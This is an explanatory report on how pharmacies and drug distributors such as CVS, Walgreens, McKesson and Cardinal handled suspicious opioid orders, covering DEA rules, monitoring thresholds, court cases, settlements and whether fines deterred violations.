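CVS tested a checklist for certain high-risk opioids in 2018. Pharmacists had to record the dose, the diagnosis, any red flags and how they had resolved them. The company dropped the checklist too, after estimating that it would add $11 million in labour costs. CVS fills more than a billion prescriptions a year, so if the $11 million was an annual cost, it would have come to about one cent per prescription.

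A year later, new software required pharmacists to call the doctor before filling a trinity or an extremely high dose. It produced so many alerts that CVS paused it and removed the requirement. Once the call was optional, pharmacists skipped it more than 80 percent of the time, according to an internal analysis that the complaint cites. They may have skipped it because of the time pressure the government describes, or because the software flagged many patients whose treatment they already knew about.

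Ohio's pharmacy board made its own findings about CVS. It put one store on indefinite probation in February 2024 for inadequate staffing. Later that year, CVS paid $1.25 million to resolve the board's claims of understaffing at 22 stores. These actions support the staffing allegations, but they don't show how many invalid opioid prescriptions were filled as a result.

### How the federal cases ended

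The clearest official finding against a large chain came in October 2012, when the DEA, after a hearing, revoked the registrations of two CVS stores in Sanford, Florida, because their pharmacists had filled prescriptions without resolving the red flags. CVS Health paid $22 million in 2015 to settle allegations about the same stores, according to the DEA's *United States Reaches $22 Million Settlement Agreement With CVS For Unlawful Distribution* (2015). The following year it paid $8 million over stores in Maryland (DEA, 2016). In the Maryland settlement, the company acknowledged that some stores had not fully met their legal obligations when dispensing controlled drugs.

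Walgreens made a similar acknowledgement in 2013, when it paid $80 million to settle federal claims about six of its Florida pharmacies and the distribution centre that supplied them. The government sued again in January 2025. It alleged that Walgreens had filled millions of invalid prescriptions and pressed pharmacists to work too fast to check them (Los Angeles Times, *Walgreens agrees to pay at least $300 million in opioid settlement*, 2025). Walgreens settled that April without admitting liability. It agreed to pay $300 million, plus $50 million if the company was sold or merged (Healthcare Brew, 2025). An agreement with DEA also requires it to maintain compliance measures, including annual training, for seven years (RISE, *Walgreens settles US opioid prescription allegations for $300M*).

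In April 2025 CVS asked the judge to dismiss most of the claims in the 2024 complaint, arguing that the government had not shown that the doctors behind more than 9,500 prescriptions had written them unlawfully (Gavin, 2025). On 13 October 2026 it settled for $315 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement also requires CVS to set up a hotline for suspected illegal dispensing, monitor prescription patterns and create a process for evaluating suspect prescribers (ConsumerAffairs, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million over opioid prescriptions*).

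In March 2024, Judge Colm Connolly dismissed the government's claim that Walmart's pharmacists had broken the law by failing to document red flags. He let the government pursue its claims that pharmacists had dispensed prescriptions that they or the company's compliance staff knew were invalid, but it still had to prove that knowledge. Walmart settled in August 2026 for $50 million without admitting liability, according to The Business Times' *Walmart settles US government's opioid lawsuit, which sought billions, for US$50 million*.

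Walmart, unlike CVS, had a system for recording refusals. Its pharmacists sent in thousands of refusal forms, and the government alleged that compliance staff failed to respond adequately (ConsumerAffairs, *Walmart agrees to $50 million settlement over opioid prescriptions*).

### Lake and Trumbull counties

The chains lost once before a jury. Lake and Trumbull counties, near Cleveland, sued CVS, Walgreens and Walmart in federal court in 2018. Their case was a bellwether, a trial meant to test legal arguments for thousands of similar suits by local governments. The counties claimed that the chains had created a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that unreasonably interferes with a community's health or safety.

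In November 2021 the jury found that an oversupply of opioids and their diversion to the black market were a public nuisance in the two counties, and that the pharmacies had helped cause it. The following year a judge ordered the three companies to pay a combined $650.9 million towards repairing the damage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Federal appeals court axes $650M opioid judgment against CVS, Walmart and Walgreens*. He also issued an injunction against them.

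The chains appealed to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. According to Law360's *Trumbull County, OH, et al v. Purdue Pharma L.P., et al*, the federal government told the court in March 2023 that the chains were wrong to claim they had only minimal duties to screen prescriptions. But the appeal depended on whether Ohio's product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims over the sale of products, as the chains argued. The Sixth Circuit referred that question of state law to Ohio's highest court in September 2023.

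On 10 December 2024, the Supreme Court of Ohio agreed with the chains by five votes to two in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*. It ruled that the counties could sue over the sale of opioids only under the statute's procedures, according to Court News Ohio. On 31 January 2025, the Sixth Circuit threw out the $650.9 million judgment and the injunction and sent the case back to the trial court, according to Bloomberg Law's *CVS, Walgreens, Walmart Evade $650 Million Ohio Opioid Judgment* (2025).

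Peter Weinberger, a lawyer for the counties, said the state ruling undermined the legal basis for opioid settlements nationwide, according to ABA Journal's *Opioid suits can't be based on nuisance law in Ohio*. Oklahoma's highest court had also rejected a public nuisance claim over opioids in 2021, against the drugmaker Johnson & Johnson. But the Ohio decision applies only to claims under Ohio law, and all three chains had already reached multibillion-dollar settlements with state and local governments. The counties lost their award because Ohio law did not allow the kind of claim they had brought, and the decision did not address whether the jury had been right about the pharmacies' conduct.

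## Why did distributors ship orders they should have stopped?

A pharmacy that fills prescriptions from a pill mill soon runs out of oxycodone and has to order more. Its distributor never meets the pharmacy's customers, but it knows how much the pharmacy buys, how fast those purchases grow and what else the pharmacy stocks. Three companies, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, control about 85 percent of the American drug supply. *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), a report by the majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, says the DEA turned its attention to distributors in 2005 because it expected this to have more effect than pursuing doctors and pharmacies one at a time.

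### Report the order, or hold it too?

The regulation 21 CFR 1301.74(b) requires a distributor to design and operate a system that identifies suspicious orders, such as those unusual in size, frequency or pattern, and to report them to the local DEA office "when discovered". It does not tell the distributor to stop those orders, so read alone, it would let a distributor report a suspicious order and still ship it.

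The DEA derived a duty to hold suspicious orders from the Controlled Substances Act, which makes a distributor's registration depend partly on "effective controls against diversion". In September 2006 the agency sent every registered distributor a letter saying that they had to not only report suspicious orders but also exercise due diligence to avoid filling any that might be diverted. That letter and another in February 2007 listed warning signs, such as a pharmacy ordering large amounts of a few controlled drugs and little else, or buying the same drug from several distributors.

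In a letter of December 2007, DEA told distributors that they had to analyse a suspicious order before completing the sale, and that monthly reports sent after shipment did not satisfy the regulation. It also refused to approve any company's monitoring system and told companies to stop relying on approval they thought they had received.

Between the letters, DEA made an example of Southwood Pharmaceuticals by revoking its registration. The distributor had sold mostly to doctors until it began supplying Florida pharmacies that filled prescriptions for internet sites. An ordinary pharmacy bought about 6,000 hydrocodone tablets a month. One of Southwood's customers bought more than 500,000 in October 2006 and again in November, according to the Federal Register's *Southwood Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Revocation of Registration* (2007). Southwood reported no suspicious orders that year, and for several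 months it e-mailed DEA to say there was no suspicious activity. A company official testified that he reported none of the Florida orders after a July 2006 conference call with DEA because by then he considered all the pharmacies suspicious.

On 17 November 2006, Southwood told three of these pharmacies that under a new policy it would stop selling them controlled drugs on 15 December. By 5 December it had shipped one of them another 1.8 million hydrocodone tablets. DEA suspended Southwood's registration the next day and revoked it in July 2007. In the revocation order, the agency called it "especially appalling" that the company had not stopped shipping at once.

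### A monitoring system as an algorithm

A distributor with thousands of customers needs software to pick out the orders that deserve attention. Masters Pharmaceutical, a national wholesaler, built a typical system after it settled an earlier DEA case in 2009. Judge Pillard (2017), in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, describes how it was meant to work:

1. For each customer and each controlled drug, the program added up the doses ordered in each of the past six calendar months. This was the baseline.
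2. The highest of the six monthly totals became the customer's threshold.
3. The program flagged and held the latest order if it took the customer's total for a 30-day period above the threshold. It did the same if the customer ordered more often than before or at odd times.
4. An employee called the pharmacy, asked for an explanation and checked it independently. The employee also obtained a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month and read its file, including notes from site visits.
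5. If everything fitted a legitimate business, Masters shipped the order. If not, it reported the order to DEA and refused to fill it.

The choice of baseline largely determines what such a system can catch. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a distributor flags a pharmacy whenever it orders more than 10 percent above the previous month. A pharmacy that starts at 5,000 tablets a month and grows by 8 percent a month never triggers the rule. After 24 months it is ordering

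5,000 × 1.08²⁴ ≈ 31,700 tablets a month,

more than six times as many as at the start. A fixed limit of 8,000 tablets would have caught it after seven months. Masters' rule would have held an order every month, because each total would exceed the previous six. But every time an employee released the order, the new total would become the threshold for the next month.

Southwood's rule was even weaker. It called for a review only if the share of controlled drugs in a customer's purchases deviated by more than 150 percent from the customer's own six-month average. Most of the internet pharmacies bought only controlled drugs, so their share was 100 percent from the first order and could not rise.

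A rule that flags changes in orders can miss a pharmacy that has served a pill mill since it opened, because its order history may be steady. To catch it, the distributor has to compare it with similar pharmacies. That produces false alarms, since a pharmacy next to a hospice or a surgical centre needs more opioids than one in a suburb. Staff therefore need the authority to make exceptions.

### Held orders at Masters

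Masters' software flagged orders from pharmacies that DEA considered illegitimate, but on hundreds of occasions employees neither reported the held order nor investigated it. Sometimes they deleted the order, or reduced it to a quantity that looked normal and then filled it. Pillard observes that this may have reduced the amount of oxycodone shipped, but it hid from DEA that a pharmacy had tried to buy an unusual amount.

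When employees did ask for an explanation, they tended to accept it. One Florida pharmacy said it served two small nursing homes, and nobody at Masters asked for their names or how many residents they had. Another said it was in a building with 60 doctors, and nobody asked whether those doctors practised in fields that call for strong opioids. Employees also justified orders as within the customer's threshold when the program had held those orders for exceeding it. In other cases they noted that they were filling an order "with reservation", without telling DEA.

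Masters also had evidence in its own accounts. It charged one pharmacy $39 for oxycodone that insurers reimbursed at $32. The pharmacy was losing money on every insured sale, so it had to recover the loss through other sales, and DEA suspected it was selling to the black market.

DEA moved to revoke Masters' registration in 2013. A DEA administrative law judge largely sided with the company. She thought Masters had to report a held order only if its staff concluded that the pharmacy was probably diverting drugs. DEA's acting administrator rejected this standard because suspicion requires much less evidence than probability. He held that an order was already suspicious if the software had held it for unusual size, frequency or pattern, and that Masters had to report it unless an investigation dispelled the suspicion.

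The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the revocation in June 2017. Under Pillard's opinion, a distributor can report a suspicious order and refuse to fill it without investigating. If it wants to ship the order, it must first clear it through a proper investigation. The court did not decide whether DEA had lawfully created the duty to hold orders, because the agency had revoked the registration solely for failures to report.

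### Sixteen reports in Colorado

McKesson introduced a new monitoring programme in 2008, after settling claims that several of its distribution centres had failed to report suspicious orders. The programme gave every customer a monthly threshold for each controlled drug and set up three levels of review. From June 2008 to May 2013, McKesson's centre in Aurora, Colorado, processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs and reported 16 as suspicious. All 16 concerned one customer that McKesson had recently dropped, according to DEA's *McKesson Agrees To Pay Record $150 Million Settlement*.

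The government alleged that Aurora had kept the number down by adjusting the thresholds. Some were so high from the start that the pharmacy would never reach them, and staff raised others when a pharmacy asked. When they saw a customer nearing its monthly limit, they sometimes raised the limit before the customer asked. A warning that a customer is near its limit could give staff time to investigate. If the government is right, Aurora's staff used it to avoid having to investigate.

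McKesson often recorded weak reasons for raising a pharmacy's threshold, the limit on its orders of controlled drugs. *Following the Pills* (Fry, 2017), a Fortune magazine account of the investigation, reports that the company raised thresholds because of the Fourth of July holiday or because another pharmacy in the area had closed years earlier. Investigators concluded that McKesson was using its threshold reviews as a sales tool. McKesson denied this, saying that only its regulatory staff could raise a threshold and that their pay had never depended on sales of controlled drugs.

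One of Aurora's customers was Platte Valley Family Pharmacy in Brighton, Colorado. Its manager's previous pharmacy had come up in the investigation that led to the 2008 settlement. Between 2008 and 2011, McKesson increased its supply of 30-milligram oxycodone to Platte Valley by 1,469 percent and reported none of the orders at the time. Colorado indicted the manager in January 2013 for his part in an oxycodone ring, and he later received a 15-year prison sentence. According to Fry, McKesson had supplied the ring unwittingly.

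McKesson says it designed the programme to find suspicious customers because it thought this more practical than judging single orders. Its staff would investigate a pharmacy, stop supplying it if they found it suspicious, and then send DEA a batch of the orders that had led them to that conclusion. The 16 reports fit this account. McKesson filed all of them in March 2012, about orders dating back to January from a pharmacy in Fort Lupton. The company also says it briefed DEA on the programme in 2008 and heard no objection for years.

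Judging customers instead of orders makes some sense, since a year of large orders may mean much more than a single one. But when a distributor reports only at the end of the process, DEA doesn't hear about the orders until the distributor has decided whether to keep the customer, and if it does keep the customer, DEA never hears about them. In the Platte Valley case, years of steep growth produced no report.

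DEA agents inspected the Aurora centre in March 2013. Between June and November, the centre reported 2,447 suspicious orders, many of them months or years old, and dropped more than twenty independent pharmacies. Some of those reports may reflect caution after the inspection more than real signs of diversion. Still, McKesson evidently had the data to identify the orders, and could do so within months once it had a strong reason to. In the 2017 settlement, it acknowledged failing to identify and report certain orders it should have detected.

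### Nine million tablets for Kermit

The House committee's staff examined five distributors' dealings with pharmacies in southwestern West Virginia, using mainly the companies' own documents. They chose striking cases and warn that these don't necessarily represent the companies' conduct elsewhere. The quantities are still hard to explain:

| Recipient | Population of the town | Opioid doses | Period |
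|---|---|---|---|
| One pharmacy in Kermit | 406 | nearly 9 million | two years |
| All pharmacies in Williamson | about 3,000 | 20.8 million | ten years |
| One pharmacy in Mount Gay-Shamrock, from Cardinal alone | 1,779 | about 6.8 million | 2006–2012 |
| One pharmacy in Oceana, from the regional distributor Miami-Luken alone | 1,394 | 4.4 million | 2009–2015 |

The Kermit figure comes to about 22,000 doses for each resident. Rural pharmacies also serve people from outside the town, so doses per resident exaggerate how unusual the shipments were. Comparing nearby pharmacies avoids this problem. The same Kermit pharmacy, Sav-Rite No. 1, received more than 13 million doses of hydrocodone and oxycodone from 2006 to 2012. Four Rite Aid pharmacies in the same postal area each received between 1.5 and 2.7 million doses over a period four years longer.

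McKesson supplied Sav-Rite with more than 5.6 million of those doses in 2006 and 2007. In May 2007 the company introduced its first programme with thresholds, initially 8,000 doses of hydrocodone a month. Sav-Rite was getting an average of 9,650 a day, about 36 times the limit. E-mails from that May show that employees had already flagged the pharmacy for closer review. In June McKesson's lawyer told DEA that the company had made a first check of all its customers except chain pharmacies and veterans' hospitals. McKesson nevertheless kept supplying Sav-Rite until a site visit in November, and in the meantime shipped roughly two million more hydrocodone tablets, by the committee's estimate.

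The file on Sav-Rite that McKesson first gave the committee contained only a two-page declaration, dated November 2007, in which the pharmacy's owner said he sold only on legitimate prescriptions. At a hearing in May 2018, McKesson's chief executive, John Hammergren, conceded that the company should have dropped the pharmacy sooner and said its systems at the time were not automated enough. That may be true, but the employees who wrote the e-mails had noticed the pharmacy without automated systems.

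After Sav-Rite lost McKesson as a supplier, a smaller distributor, H.D. Smith, began supplying it in December 2007 and shipped almost 1.5 million doses by April 2009. H.D. Smith visited the pharmacy in November 2008, and the pharmacy's owner said he inferred that diversion was likely, but the company did not restrict his orders. Kraakman's doubt about whether one gatekeeper's refusal can prevent misconduct therefore applies to distributors as well as pharmacies, even though three firms dominate the industry.

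### Why thresholds went up

Cardinal Health raised the hydrocodone threshold for Hurley Drug Company, a Williamson pharmacy, five times between 9 and 23 June 2008. The increases brought the limit to 155,000 doses a month, fifteen times its original level. House Energy and Commerce Committee staff found no recorded reason for any of them. Hurley never reached the new limit in almost three years. Its average purchases in 2009 were about a third of the limit, so they could have doubled without triggering a review.

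Cardinal had reasons on file for the growing orders from Family Discount Pharmacy in Mount Gay-Shamrock. In June 2008 the pharmacy asked for a higher limit because one doctor, Katherine Hoover, was writing more hydrocodone prescriptions. Cardinal agreed without asking about her, as far as the documents show. Three months later it learned that two pharmacists in Kentucky were refusing to fill her prescriptions, but there is no sign that it reconsidered the limit. At least three times, Family Discount also attributed its growing orders to another pharmacy's closure, which Cardinal could have checked with a phone call.

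The threshold twice interrupted deliveries to Family Discount in December 2009, and in January Cardinal raised it to about 150,000 doses. That April, a Cardinal business consultant told colleagues in an e-mail that the company had been "at risk of losing Family Discount as a customer" because of the interruption. This shows how the commercial side could press for a higher limit, but it doesn't prove that such pressure caused the January increase. At H.D. Smith, a representative recommended higher limits for Hurley about six months after the company had reported concerns about the pharmacy to DEA.

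A distributor that refuses an opioid order may risk losing much more revenue than the value of the tablets, because an offended pharmacy can move its other purchases to a competitor as well. Fry cites Fortune's estimate that oxycodone and hydrocodone made up about 1.5 percent of McKesson's revenue in 2015, so the profit on opioids alone may not explain the pressure to ship.

George Barrett, the executive chairman of Cardinal's board, told the 2018 hearing that the company probably should have set the thresholds differently and lowered them sooner. He said he had no reason to doubt the good intentions of the staff who assessed requests, and that orders now stop at the limit. A committee member's statement to the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) summarised another argument from distributors, that they do not create demand and only fill orders from licensed pharmacies for prescriptions by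 licensed doctors. Pill mills had exploited this same reliance on the doctor's licence, and the Act required distributors to maintain controls of their own.

Distributors could also have learned more about the doctors than this argument suggests. H.D. Smith obtained dispensing data from Tug Valley Pharmacy in Williamson and found that two doctors had written 87 percent of its hydrocodone prescriptions. Cardinal told the committee that it did not request data identifying prescribers and patients, because federal privacy law protected that information.

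### Blocking without reporting, and reporting without blocking

DEA wanted distributors both to report suspicious orders and to block them, but distributors often did only one. From May 2008 to July 2013, McKesson blocked 1,934 orders for hydrocodone and oxycodone from West Virginia pharmacies and reported none of them. Until July 2007, AmerisourceBergen sent DEA monthly reports of suspicious orders but blocked none. H.D. Smith told DEA in April 2008 about the two doctors behind Tug Valley's prescriptions but kept supplying the pharmacy.

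The main problem with blocking an order without reporting it is that the pharmacy can place the order with another distributor, which has no way of knowing about the refusal. Only DEA receives reports from enough companies to notice a pharmacy trying one distributor after another. If a distributor reports an order but ships it anyway, investigators at least get a lead, but the tablets reach the pharmacy before anyone can act on it.

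Miami-Luken had hardly any system for spotting suspicious orders. Its chairman told the committee that before 2013 employees had judged orders by "one's feeling". The company first reported an order that exceeded a monthly threshold in May 2014, more than six years after the DEA's third letter.

### Was the rule too vague?

The industry argues that DEA never clearly wrote down what it expected. The regulation sets no threshold for an unusual size and doesn't define a normal pattern. Masters argued in court that the only check a distributor had to make on a customer was whether it held valid registrations. According to the FDA Law Blog, DEA developed its view through conference talks, settlements and decisions in individual cases, and so avoided the public consultation that a new regulation would have required. Hull (2018), who was one of Masters' lawyers in the case, repeats the complaint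 in *DEA Administrative Decisions*, writing that the agency still had not clarified the rule after it beat Masters.

McKesson told the House committee that in 2008 some local DEA offices had asked it to stop sending lists of excessive orders because the lists were swamping their fax machines and weren't useful. McKesson took this to mean that DEA wanted reports about problem pharmacies instead. But the agreement it signed with DEA that May required it to report suspicious orders, and to send those reports to headquarters rather than the local offices. The committee found no documents confirming that DEA had agreed to let McKesson report customers instead of orders.

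Vagueness is a fair excuse for disagreement about whether an order 20 percent above normal is suspicious. It can't explain why Masters' employees deleted orders that the company's software had held, or why McKesson shipped 36 times its own limit to Kermit, because in both cases the companies ignored limits they had set themselves.

The industry had a better legal argument on the duty to hold orders, since the regulation mentions only reporting and the Masters court left the question open. The SUPPORT Act of 2018 did not fully settle it. The House staff report observes that the Act wrote the reporting duty into the statute, but not the rules on shipping a suspicious order. But another part of the Act refers to distributors' responsibility to "identify, stop, and report suspicious orders".

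Several trial courts have since found that the duty existed all along. The Circuit Court of Kanawha County's *Order Granting City/County Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2022) did so in the West Virginia suits against McKesson, Cardinal and AmerisourceBergen. The judges inferred that the SUPPORT Act didn't include the duty because Congress saw no need to create one that distributors already had, but that is a lot to infer from an omission. They also made a simpler and more convincing argument that a company's controls can't be effective if it identifies an order as suspicious and then ships it before finding out whether the tablets are likely to be diverted.

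The Masters ruling also gave distributors a reason to report more than they needed to. A company that reports and refuses every flagged order is safe from the charge Masters lost on, while one that clears some of those orders has to defend each investigation. The National Law Review predicted that almost all distributors would have to change how they reported, and doubted that the extra reports would help DEA. McKesson had already started reporting more. It reported no suspicious orders from West Virginia between 2006 and July 2013, but by December 2017 it had sent DEA more than 10,000 reports about the state's pharmacies.

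## Did fines and lawsuits make refusal pay?

McKesson's Aurora centre began reporting suspicious orders in large numbers only after DEA agents inspected it in 2013. Fines and lawsuits should give a distributor a reason to report before an inspector arrives, but for most of the opioid boom they were small, late or both.

### When a penalty deters

The usual economic test for deterrence goes back to the economist Gary Becker. A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

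p × F > g

where p is the probability of having to pay, F is the size of the penalty and g is the gain from breaking the rule. A $10,000 fine with a 1 in 20 chance of payment counts as $500, so it deters only violations worth less than that.

For a distributor, g includes more than the profit on the tablets, because a pharmacy whose order it refuses may take all its business elsewhere. Suppose a pharmacy buys $3 million of medicines a year and the distributor earns 2 percent on them, or $60,000. Twenty suspicious opioid orders make up $100,000 of those purchases and earn the distributor $2,000. In 2008 the law allowed a penalty of up to $10,000 for each failure to report, so the maximum for the twenty orders was $200,000. If the distributor expected to lose only the opioid profit by refusing, any chance of the full penalty above 1 percent would deter it from filling the orders. If it expected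 to lose the whole account, the chance would have to exceed 30 percent.

How much a distributor loses by refusing a pharmacy's orders depends on what other distributors do. Sav-Rite in Kermit had a new supplier a month after McKesson cut it off. If every distributor had refused to sell the pharmacy the tablets, refusing would have cost each of them only the profit on those tablets. Penalties against one company at a time don't get all distributors to refuse.

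The fines were also mainly for failing to report, so a distributor could reduce its exposure to them by reporting a pharmacy and continuing to supply it, as H.D. Smith did with Tug Valley. Doing so kept the customer but risked action against the distributor's registration.

### McKesson pays twice

McKesson first settled in May 2008, for $13.25 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *McKesson Corporation Agrees to Pay More than $13 Million to Settle Claims* (2008), three of its distribution centres had filled hundreds of suspicious orders from pharmacies that served illegal internet sites. At a meeting in September 2005, DEA officials had warned the company about such sales. McKesson admitted no liability. It also agreed to temporarily stop distributing hydrocodone and alprazolam from two of its 31 centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *McKesson to settle U.S. claims*.

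At $10,000 per violation, the maximum penalty for 1,325 unreported orders is $13.25 million. The government also accused McKesson of ignoring unusually large orders from other pharmacies and clinics, so there may have been more violations. Still, the low statutory maximum probably limited the fine as much as any leniency by prosecutors.

McKesson paid $150 million, then a record, in a second settlement in January 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice's *McKesson Agrees to Pay Record $150 Million Settlement for Failure to Report* says the company committed similar violations between 2008 and 2013 and did not fully follow the compliance programme it had designed after the first case. This time McKesson had to suspend sales of controlled drugs from centres in Colorado, Ohio, Michigan and Florida for several years. It also had to hire an independent monitor, the first in a civil penalty settlement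 of this kind.

Both fines were small for a company of McKesson's size. McKesson earned about $990 million on revenue of roughly $102 billion in the year to March 2008, so the first fine equaled about five days' profit. In the year to March 2016 it earned about $2.3 billion on revenue of $191 billion, so the second equaled about 24 days' profit. In 2012 the company paid more than $190 million, a larger sum than either fine, to resolve claims that it had reported inflated drug prices and caused Medicaid to overpay, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *McKesson Corp. Pays U.S. More Than $190 Million*.

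The deterrence test compares the fine with what McKesson gained from the orders it should have refused, not with its total profit. That gain cannot be computed, because McKesson does not publish its profit on controlled drugs and nobody has established how many of its orders were illegitimate. How likely the company thought a penalty was at the time is also unknown.

Fortune estimated that oxycodone and hydrocodone made up 1.5 percent of McKesson's revenue, which implies sales of nearly $3 billion a year. At the company's average net margin of 1.2 percent, the profit was about $34 million a year. If McKesson should have refused a fifth of those sales, it would have gained about $34 million over five years by making them. By this rough calculation, the prospect of a $150 million fine would have deterred McKesson if it had put the chance of paying above 23 percent. The real margin on opioids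 could be several times higher, which would raise that threshold, as would the risk of losing customers by refusing orders.

So the 2017 fine may well have exceeded McKesson's direct profit from the orders behind it. But it came nearly four years after the period it covered, and during that period the only such fine McKesson had itself paid was $13.25 million in 2008. The company's repeated violations are better evidence than any of these sums that the 2008 fine did not deter it.

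### Cardinal, AmerisourceBergen and Rochester

Cardinal Health similarly paid $34 million in 2008 over unreported suspicious orders and another $44 million in 2016, after DEA had barred its centre in Lakeland, Florida, from shipping controlled drugs for two years. AmerisourceBergen paid no federal fine when DEA suspended its Orlando centre's registration in 2007, and DEA restored the registration within months. West Virginia collected $20 million from Cardinal and $16 million from AmerisourceBergen in 2017, and $37 million from McKesson in 2019.

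In April 2019 federal prosecutors charged a much smaller company, Rochester Drug Cooperative in New York State, with drug trafficking. It was the first distributor to face such federal charges. Its oxycodone sales had grown from 4.7 million tablets in 2012 to 42.2 million in 2016. Over those years its staff identified about 8,300 potentially suspicious orders and reported four. The cooperative admitted the conduct, paid $20 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, and filed for bankruptcy the following year.

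A jury convicted its former chief executive, Laurence Doud, in 2022 of conspiring to distribute controlled drugs and to defraud the government, and a judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison. Prosecutors said his pay had more than doubled to over $1.5 million as sales grew. A prison sentence punishes someone who could have stopped the shipments, while a corporate fine falls mainly on the owners, who may never have heard of the pharmacy involved. No executive of the three largest distributors has faced a comparable conviction over opioid shipments.

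On 29 December 2022 the Justice Department sued AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora) in federal court in Philadelphia. It alleged that the company had failed to report at least hundreds of thousands of suspicious orders since 2014. It also alleged that in two cases the company knew people were probably selling its drugs for cash in pharmacy parking lots. AmerisourceBergen replied that the government had picked five pharmacies out of the tens of thousands the company served. In November 2023 the judge dismissed part of the suit and let the rest proceed.

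This case could be far more expensive than the earlier ones. The SUPPORT Act of 2018 raised the maximum penalty for a distributor's failure to report from $10,000 to $100,000 per violation, so 100,000 violations after the change could in theory bring penalties of up to $10 billion. In the example of the pharmacy with twenty suspicious orders, a 3 percent chance of the full penalty would now be enough to outweigh losing the account, down from 30 percent.

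### The national settlement

Federal fines soon became a small part of what distributors paid. Thousands of states, counties and cities had sued them, and Carrier Management (2025) reports that McKesson, Cardinal and AmerisourceBergen completed a settlement of up to $21 billion in 2022. McKesson pays about 38 percent and the other two about 31 percent each, over 18 years. The final amount depends on how many local governments take part. Most of the money must go towards preventing and treating addiction. The companies admitted no wrongdoing.

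If they pay the full amount in equal instalments over 18 years, they would pay about $1.17 billion a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, those payments were worth about $13.6 billion at the start. McKesson's share would be about $440 million a year, nearly three times its 2017 fine.

The settlement also regulates how the companies decide whether to ship an order. Employees who monitor orders must not report to the sales department, and their pay must not depend on sales targets for controlled drugs. Sales staff must not make decisions about the monitoring programme. The companies must not warn a pharmacy that it is nearing its threshold or suggest that it ask for an increase. They must report suspicious orders and refuse to ship them. They must also fund a shared data system. These terms last ten years, and an outside monitor checks compliance for the first five.

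These rules may do more to change behaviour than the payments do. The companies owe the $21 billion for past conduct, so refusing a doubtful order today doesn't reduce the bill. Separating compliance from sales makes it less likely that the person deciding on an order will worry about losing the customer. Because the same rules bind all three companies, a pharmacy that one of them refuses has fewer other places to buy opioids.

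### City of Huntington v. AmerisourceBergen

Huntington, West Virginia, and surrounding Cabell County stayed out of the national settlement, hoping to win more. They had sued the three distributors in 2017 for creating a public nuisance and wanted about $2.5 billion for a 15-year programme of prevention, treatment and recovery. Between 2001 and 2018, 1,002 people died of opioid-related overdoses in the county.

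Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling* cites the claim that more than 127 million painkillers reached the county from 2006 to 2014. That is roughly 1,300 tablets per person over nine years in a county of about 96,000 people. The later appeals court opinion gives a total of 122.1 per person for the same period, but that figure is probably a yearly average.

The case went to trial without a jury in May 2021, with 70 witnesses. On 4 July 2022, Faber (2022) ruled for the distributors in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation et al*. The judge held that West Virginia's public nuisance law did not cover the distribution of medicines. He found that even if it did, the distributors had acted reasonably, because they only had to avoid supplying pharmacies that were essentially "adjuncts of the illicit market". In his view, doctors,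 pharmacists and the people who diverted the drugs had caused the harm. He also rejected the $2.5 billion plan because it would pay for the consequences of addiction without restricting anything the distributors did.

A month later, more than 100 other West Virginia cities and counties settled with the same companies for $400 million. Huntington and Cabell County appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The Fourth Circuit asked West Virginia's highest court whether distributing a controlled drug could create a public nuisance, but the state court declined to answer while the facts were in dispute. On 28 October 2025, a unanimous panel of three Fourth Circuit judges overturned Faber's judgment and sent the case back to him (Keenan, 2025, *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*).

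She held that West Virginia law allowed the claim and that Faber had misread the distributors' duty. The Controlled Substances Act requires them to examine each order for signs of diversion, even after they have approved the pharmacy as a customer. She reasoned that once a pharmacy has become part of the illicit market, much of the damage has already happened.

Thresholds were central to her reasoning. AmerisourceBergen's monthly limit was three times the pharmacy's average over the previous four months. Cardinal used four times the average for pharmacies of similar size, and McKesson multiplied a pharmacy's past purchases. A limit like AmerisourceBergen's rises quickly with the orders it is supposed to check. A pharmacy that had been buying 5,000 tablets a month could increase its orders by 60 percent every month without reaching the limit, and after six months it would be buying

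5,000 × 1.6⁶ ≈ 84,000 tablets a month.

The companies raised the limits as well. An AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies that they were close to their limits, so that they could ask for higher ones and avoid having orders reported to DEA. One pharmacy in the county still exceeded its limit 775 times between 2007 and 2011, and AmerisourceBergen reported 16 of those orders. As Keenan acknowledged, raising a limit did not in itself break any DEA rule, but it could let suspicious orders through without review. She told Faber to consider this evidence when he decided whether the distributors had helped cause the harm.

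On causation, she wrote that a later wrong by someone else doesn't excuse an earlier one if the later wrong was reasonably foreseeable. According to trial evidence, the top 1 percent of prescribers in the county accounted for more than 40 percent of opioid doses in a given year. One of them, Deleno Webb, prescribed over 14 million doses between 1997 and 2017, or roughly 1,900 a day. He eventually lost his licence. The distributors had access to data that could have identified such doctors, and one pharmacy had e-mailed AmerisourceBergen a list that included Webb's name.

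The Fourth Circuit also held that a court could order the distributors to pay for repairing the damage, but it did not find them liable. The distributors told Faber in January 2026 that the decision left his findings of fact intact, according to Mealey's *Parties Debate State Of Public Nuisance Opioid Case After Remand* (2026). At a hearing in May, the plaintiffs' lawyer Paul Farrell argued that those findings rested on the wrong legal standard.

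On 18 November 2026 Judge Faber ruled for the distributors again. He attributed the volume of opioids to "overprescribing—and not illegal prescribing" (Jenkins, 2026, *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*). He wrote that most doctors had followed the accepted standard of care in good faith and that distributors received bulk orders without seeing prescriptions. He asked how filling such orders could be unreasonable. Farrell said the plaintiffs would appeal.

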